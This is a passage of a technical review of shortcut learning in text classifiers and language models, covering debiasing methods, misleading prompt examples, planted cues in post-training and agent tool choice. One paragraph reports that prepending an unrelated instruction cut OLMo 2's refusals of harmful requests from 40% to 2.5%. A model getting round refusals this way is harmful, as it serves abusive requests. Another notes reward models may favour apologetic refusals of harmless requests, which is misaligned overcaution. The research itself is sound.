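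Much of this gain may come from balancing the classes, since equal-sized groups contain as many toxic comments as non-toxic ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava built groups from ten insult words, which cover none of the identities, BERT still reached 64.8%. It reached 68.2% after they filtered such words with UNMASK's statistical tests. Idrissi and colleagues got 67.5% from class balancing alone. Knowing the identity cues probably adds only a few of the thirteen points.

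### Why the best method differs between tasks

Last-layer retraining can only reweight features that the network has already learned. On CivilComments those features seem adequate, and the main problem is that the final classifier predicts "toxic" too rarely. Product of experts helps less with this because it weights examples by how well the shortcut cues predict their labels and doesn't balance the classes.

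In MNLI, counterexamples to the overlap rule are so rare that the network may never learn to connect word order with the label. A new last layer can't supply what the rest of the network hasn't learned, whereas product of experts changes the whole network. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly argue that the cues for inference are spread over three labels in ways that a frozen network can't correct.

BERT's drop to 37.9% on MNLI's worst group needs another explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% with last-layer retraining. They balanced the true negation groups and used held-out data, while Ravuru and Srivastava balanced many cues at once and used training examples. The method was also unstable for BERT, with three runs at Kirichenko and colleagues' original settings scoring 52%, 72% and 80% on all of MNLI. The ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect this setup.

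### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Weakening an identity cue can lower worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. With product of experts, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% using UNMASK's cues and 69.3% using the ten insult words. Compared with the average of the simpler versions, UNMASK's version was more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about each, by up to 5.9 points. Accuracy averaged over the 16 groups differed by at most 0.6 points between methods.

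For example, suppose a classifier flags any comment with a score above 0, and the word "Muslim" adds 1 to the score.

| Comment mentioning Muslims | Score from the other words | With the identity cue | Without the identity cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.5 | 0.5, wrongly flagged | −0.5, correctly passed |
| Subtly abusive | −0.3 | 0.7, correctly flagged | −0.3, missed |

The classifier had been catching some abuse by relying on the identity cue. Without the cue, it has to recognize that abuse from the other words, and the method doesn't guarantee that it can. Toxic comments tend to be the worst groups in this dataset, so worst-group accuracy falls even though the classifier depends less on identity. A moderator could lower the threshold to catch more abuse, but that would bring back some of the false alarms.

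### Training on several tasks

Another approach adds training tasks instead of targeting the cues. Tu and colleagues trained one network on several datasets, with a separate output layer for each, and minimized the sum of the datasets' average losses. They added SNLI and the paraphrase datasets QQP and PAWS when MNLI was the main task, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was QQP. They chose models by accuracy on ordinary validation data, so the method used no group labels.

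| Model | HANS, one task | HANS, several tasks | PAWS, one task | PAWS, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 62.5% | 68.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 74.1% | 72.8% | 42.6% | 51.7% |

BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from lexical-overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. RoBERTa didn't improve, perhaps because its pretraining already let it learn what it could from MNLI's counterexamples. Both models improved by more than nine points on PAWS but remained far below the roughly 70% accuracy of always answering "not a paraphrase".

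The added data helped mainly by making the few counterexamples in the main dataset more useful. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 fully overlapping non-paraphrases from QQP, BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain. Removing the same number of random pairs lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Removing overlap counterexamples from the added MNLI data lowered accuracy no more than removing other MNLI pairs at random, within the margin of error. As with pretraining, the method needs some counterexamples to work.

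Kulkarni and colleagues used no additional datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on the main task while it continued to predict masked words in the same texts, and they penalized large values in the final representation h:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{masked}} + \beta \left( \lVert h_{\text{task}} \rVert_1 + \lVert h_{\text{masked}} \rVert_1 \right)$$

The constants α and β set the strength of the two additions. Predicting masked words requires information about the whole text, and the penalty limits how much the representation can hold. Kulkarni and colleagues hoped the combination would favor features useful for both tasks over a cue useful only for classification.

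The benefit was modest on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, where worst-group accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.7%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. On CivilComments, it rose from 61.3% to 68.2%, close to group DRO's 69.9%. The method helped little or not at all in networks without pretraining, probably because they couldn't learn to predict masked words well from the task's data alone.

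### Classifying by generating the text

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

For text, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a small language model with a special label marker at the start of each comment. The model learns to predict every word from the marker and the words before it:

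$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

The developer classifies a new comment by running the model once with each marker and picking the label that makes the text more probable. The model can't minimize the training loss by relying on one telltale word, because it has to predict all the others too. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier soon stopped learning from majority examples, while the generative one kept learning from both majority and minority examples.

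A generative classifier still uses the cue. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so the word alone would add about 2.5 to the log-odds of toxicity. That is enough to outweigh the rarity of toxic comments. Ideally, the other words in "I am a gay man" provide stronger evidence that the comment is harmless.

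On CivilComments, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for average-loss training, 55.6% for Just Train Twice and 58.1% for class balancing. But its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for average-loss training, which is a large loss for a gain of eight points on the worst group. About 11% of the training comments are toxic, so a model that always answered "non-toxic" would be right more often than the generative classifier.

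Li and colleagues also tested both approaches with the same network. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% when the label marker came at the end of the comment, so that the model learned to predict the text and then the label, and 61.4% when the marker came at the start. The benefit therefore comes from predicting the text *given the label*, not just from extra practice at predicting words.

All these models started from random weights, and none beats a fine-tuned BERT by much. In the studies above, BERT trained to minimize average loss scored between 55.6% and 63.7% on the worst of the 16 groups. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) started from pretrained BERT and BART models and applied a generative objective to hypothesis-only bias in SNLI and MNLI.

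Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that the approach should fail when the intended feature is noisy. A simple generative classifier almost ignored the spurious feature when the intended one was reliable, but did worse than an ordinary classifier on both majority and minority examples when the intended feature was noisier. Entailment could therefore be a difficult case, since its intended feature depends on subtle relations between two sentences.

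### Group labels for choosing settings

*Just Train Twice* allows group labels on a small validation set. Kulkarni and colleagues used such labels to choose settings for their full MNLI and CivilComments results, including those for average-loss training. They also measured how much the labels contributed, using a sample of 13,770 training and 2,039 validation comments from CivilComments.

| Worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
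|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 52.5% | 68.0% |
| Masked words and penalty | 53.7% | 69.4% |

Group labels in the validation data raised worst-group accuracy by about 16 points for every method, while the choice of method changed it by about two. Without group labels, the differences between methods were also smaller than the variation between runs. Labeling a validation set was therefore especially useful, as in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, although it lowered average accuracy by two or three points.

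Li and colleagues avoid group labels by using class-balanced validation accuracy to choose models. Setlur and colleagues require only a description of the attribute, not human group labels. Their approach suggests a cheaper way to choose settings, which is to have a language model label the validation data too. Its labeling errors would affect the worst-group scores, especially for small groups.

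## Shortcuts learned from prompts, preferences and rewards

Developers rarely fine-tune today's large language models as classifiers. Instead, they show a model examples in a prompt, or post-train it on good answers, preferences and rewards. An irrelevant feature can correlate with the right answer in any of these, and the model may then use that feature as a shortcut.

### Examples that fit two rules

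A prompt with a few solved examples works like a very small training set, and several rules often fit it equally well. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which rule GPT-3 follows. Each prompt had 16 examples in which the true label and a second feature always agreed. For instance, all the entailed sentence pairs had complete word overlap and none of the others did. The labels were 0 and 1, and the prompt did not describe the task. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 new examples in which the label and the feature disagreed.

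They compared the original GPT-3 model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often the answers on MNLI followed the second feature instead of entailment. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Second feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
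| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Davinci usually followed word overlap, while text-davinci-002 more often followed entailment but still gave the overlap answer 39% of the time. Instruction training may explain the difference, although the two models' pretraining data also differed. The study does not compare model sizes, because smaller models often did no better than chance on inference. On CivilComments, neither model's answers clearly tracked toxicity more than the identity mentioned, or the reverse. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that ignored both features would get the same score.

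Si and colleagues also replaced half of the examples with counterexamples, so that the second feature no longer predicted the label. Across inference, toxicity and question answering, the average share of answers that followed the intended feature rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002. Describing the task in words worked slightly better for text-davinci-002 (71.3%) but hardly helped davinci (41.1%). With balanced examples, text-davinci-002 still gave the wrong answer almost a third of the time, though some of these errors may have nothing to do with the second feature.

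Informative examples still matter for newer and larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on two tasks, including naming the sport that goes with a country. It varied only the examples in the prompt and kept the test questions the same. Both models were more accurate when the examples identified the task than when they were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with more examples.

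### Model size and misleading examples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a cue, either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the prompt examples with one label, and then to test examples with a different label. The next table averages their results for the OPT family of language models over four datasets, three on sentiment and one on offensive language.

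| OPT parameters | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with a misleading word | Accuracy with a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

Adding the cue only to the prompt, or only to the test examples, changed accuracy by less than five points. The large drops therefore come from the link between cue and label in the prompt. One cued example out of eight was enough to cause a large drop.

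Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, citing their larger drops in accuracy. The table only partly supports this. The misleading word reduced the largest model's accuracy the most, but the misleading sentence lowered accuracy by about 30 to 33 points in all four models, and the two larger ones remained slightly more accurate than the two smaller ones. A comparison of two GPT-2 models is even less informative, because the smaller one was already at chance without the cue and its accuracy had little room to fall.

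*When Context Misleads* (2026) also finds that larger models can do worse. It tested Qwen3 base models on prompts whose examples suggested a false rule. Larger models were better at learning from ordinary examples but less resistant to misleading ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much more capable model, scored only 13.56% on resistance. Both trends may occur because larger models are better at inferring rules from examples, including false rules. Following the examples isn't always a mistake, because the user may want the model to follow them.

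Such trends can reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by McKenzie and colleagues in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, so the outcome perfectly predicts the right answer. Models trained with up to roughly 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations scored near chance, and those trained with more scored below it. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

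The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering reduces reliance on shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* found that adding solved examples did not fix shortcuts such as word overlap and negation, and suggests that step-by-step reasoning is more promising. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), however, longer reasoning made all the Claude models worse at predicting grades when the prompt had no examples, apparently because they began to rely on the wrong features. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. Adding solved examples removed the problem for every model, probably because the examples showed which features mattered.

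### Planted cues in post-training

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, by Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, covers the widest range of model sizes. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a pattern planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one math dataset, the correct solutions always contained certain common words. In another, every answer was between 1 and 5. In a dataset of questions about documents, the preferred response was always "no answer".

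The study used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also use bad answers, and make the good ones more probable relative to them. Training one model for each combination of three model sizes, nine datasets, three methods and two planted shares produced 162 models. The table shows how accuracy on broader test data changed when the planted share rose from 10% to 90%.

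| Planted regularity | Method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math: certain words in correct solutions | SFT | 46.8% → 48.2% | 53.0% → 51.2% | 65.6% → 70.6% |
| Math: answers between 1 and 5 | SFT | 48.2% → 54.6% | 51.0% → 62.6% | 62.2% → 75.8% |
| Math: answers between 1 and 5 | KTO | 71.4% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 75.2% | 87.6% → 82.0% |
| Documents: always "no answer" | SFT | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
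| Documents: always "no answer" | KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |
| Documents: always "no answer" | DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |

Shuieh and colleagues consider the evidence that larger models are more robust inconclusive, and their results support this. On two of the nine datasets, most models scored close to zero. Averaged over the other seven and all three methods, the higher planted share lowered the scores of the 3-billion-parameter model by about 2.5 points, the 8-billion model by 4.0 and the 70-billion model by 2.0. The 70-billion model also had the largest single drop, 40 points.

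DPO often looks robust here, but this may partly be because it changed the models less, as SFT used a learning rate almost seven times as high. Some accuracies also rose with the higher planted share, which suggests that the datasets differed in other ways. The tests measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so they could miss a shortcut that causes errors only on rare counterexamples.

### Cues in preference data

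Preference data consist of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers use these data to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the training of another model. If the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, the other model can learn to produce that feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such features by running the discovery and statistical steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark for reward models. In the safety part, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Nearly all answers with this feature had the same label, presumably "chosen", since the benchmark's safety prompts include harmful requests. Length and formatting mostly marked rejected answers in the focus part. Headings were a cue in the factuality part, as was a teacherly opening phrase in the math part. None of the 95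 candidate cues passed the statistical tests in the part on following precise instructions.

An apologetic refusal, like negation in MNLI, is partly legitimate evidence. Refusing is the right response to some requests, but a reward model that scores every apology highly would also reward refusals of harmless requests. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these cues, but their results show that one could get some of the benchmark's items right from the cues alone. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model uses no shortcuts.

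### Sentence structure and topic

Sentence structure can also become a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Every kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech, so a sentence's structure revealed its topic. They tested the models on the same kinds of facts, using either the usual structure or one from another topic. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-trained versions.

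| Test sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording, usual topic | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Training wording, other topic | 42% | 51% | 40% |
| Opposite meaning, usual topic | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase, usual topic | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Paraphrase, other topic | 44% | 63% | 50% |

Increasing model size did not remove the problem. The 13-billion-parameter model handled paraphrases best on the usual topic, but it lost 34 points when the topic changed, compared with 9 for the 1-billion-parameter model. All three models also kept giving the original answer when key words in the sentence were replaced by their opposites.

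The evidence is weaker for models that the researchers did not train themselves. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with reworded prompts was 69% for "in-domain" templates and 36% for "cross-domain" ones. But the researchers classed a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model usually does worse on rewordings of prompts it has failed, so some of this gap would appear even without a link between structure and topic.

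The researchers also studied how sentence structure affects refusals. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. Adding an instruction from an unrelated reasoning task before each request lowered the refusal rate to 2.5%. The instruction's meaning may explain much of the drop, since random words with the same grammatical structure lowered the rate only to 21.5%. Putting these random words after the request instead raised the rate to 55%.

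### Choosing a tool for the wrong reason

In an agent, a shortcut can affect an intermediate step without changing the final answer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which Python is useful. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index entry, to every factual question, then tested the agent on math problems with and without the cue.

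The web-index tag raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1% on grade-school math problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. Accuracy on the grade-school problems was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the shortcut. Another cue, a request to put the answer between tags, lowered accuracy on the same problems more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

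Attaching cues that suggested Python to the math problems had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which the agent learned when search helps but made little progress with Python. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between about 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since attaching the Python-like cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The contrast between the tools suggests that getting better at using a tool can make an agent more prone to shortcuts, but the comparison involves only two tools and one model.

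Counterexamples were effective. When 80% of the cued training questions called for search, the answer-tag cue still added 11.7 points of needless searches on the harder math problems, but at 70% it added none. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this threshold applies to other cues and longer training.

They also tried to correct the shortcut directly. GPT-5 Nano, another language model, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for every unnecessary one:

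$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

The task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the penalty, searches on math problems fell to between 0% and 0.3%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Nobody needs to know the cue to apply the penalty, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with 30 training steps, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

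### Group DRO and GRPO

In 2026, researchers adapted group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, to the post-training of language models. Some combined it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that Yang and colleagues used for their agents. A group in GRPO is a set of answers to one prompt, whereas a group in group DRO is a set of prompts or training examples.

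GRPO has the model write several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards r. The advantage of answer j determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the answers to this prompt. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The calculation has no safeguard for groups of prompts on which the model does poorly.

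### Difficulty bins as groups

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group math problems by how often the model has recently solved them. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves. Each bin b has a score S<sub>b</sub>, a moving average of its recent mean loss L<sub>b</sub>, and a weight w<sub>b</sub>:

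$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta L_b, \qquad w_b = e^{\eta S_b}$$

The constant β sets how quickly old losses fade, and η sets how strongly the weights respond. The method limits both scores and weights, then multiplies the advantages in each bin by the bin's weight. Because old losses fade, a bin with a constantly high loss doesn't keep gaining weight, as it would in the original group DRO algorithm.

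The choice of loss is questionable, though. It comes from GRPO's objective, in which the advantages for each prompt add up to zero. Before the model is updated on its new answers, the main part of the loss therefore averages zero for both easy and hard problems. Differences between bins can come only from later updates on the same answers and from a penalty for moving away from the original model.

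A separate method leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four. In theory, the number for each bin should be proportional to the square root of the variance v<sub>b</sub> of its training signal:

$$n_b = \bar{n}\, \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_k q_k \sqrt{v_k}}$$

Here n̄ is the average number of answers per problem and q<sub>k</sub> is the share of problems in bin k. If n̄ is 4 and there are two equally common bins, one with nine times the variance of the other, the model would write six answers to each problem in the noisier bin and two to each problem in the other.

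Panaganti and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3 base models. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers from each run's best checkpoint was right.

| Parameters | GRPO | With weighted bins | With reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains in overall performance are between five and seven points and do not shrink steadily with size. The only evidence on worst-group accuracy is a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 37.7% with a group DRO method based on fixed classes of problems and to 39.6% with the moving-average version.

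### Data sources as groups

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, use data sources as groups, such as code, multilingual text and science. Instead of weighting the losses, their method chooses which source to train on next. It picks the source k with the highest value of

$$\hat{L}_k + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}}$$

L̂<sub>k</sub> is the source's average loss, with recent batches counting more, and N<sub>k</sub> is the effective number of recent batches from it. The constant c controls how much the method favors sources it hasn't used lately. If c is 0.5, a source with a loss of 0.9 and four recent batches scores 1.15, while one with a loss of 1.0 and 25 recent batches scores 1.10. The second term is necessary because the method measures the loss only of the source it picks, and the worst source changes between 20 and 41 times per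 1,000 steps on average, depending on the training method.

The table compares the new method with sampling sources uniformly. Each cell lists the accuracy for uniform sampling first and for the new method second.

| Training method | Model | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2% → 28.5% | 39.4% → 37.9% |
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 25.3% |
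| DPO | Qwen2.5 3B | 76.8% → 79.3% | 80.5% → 81.6% |
| DPO | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% → 77.4% | 81.1% → 81.9% |
| GRPO, reasoning puzzles | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.9% → 21.8% | 29.0% → 28.7% |
| GRPO, common-sense questions | GLM4 9B | 77.9% → 84.9% | 84.1% → 87.7% |

The lowest accuracy rose in all six cases, by between 1.4 and 7.0 points, while the average fell in three. For Qwen2.5 3B, another method did slightly better, at 80.3%, but it requires first training a specialist model for every source. The new method adds almost no training time, at 21.94 seconds per step compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling. Zang and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models would benefit as much.

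These studies are only indirect evidence about spurious correlations, because neither defines its groups by a cue. A model can have a low loss on a code dataset even if it solves most of the examples with a shortcut. Grouping by difficulty is closer to grouping by cue, since a model that relies on a cue will fail on the counterexamples, which then move into the harder bins and may get more weight. Just Train Twice uses a model's errors in a similar way. But the harder bins also contain problems that are difficult for other reasons, and Panaganti and colleagues did not check whether their models relied less on any cue.

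Grouping by success would also miss shortcuts that hardly affect the reward. In the tool experiment, the web-index tag caused many needless searches but changed accuracy on grade-school problems by only 1.4 points, so these problems would have stayed in nearly the same bins.
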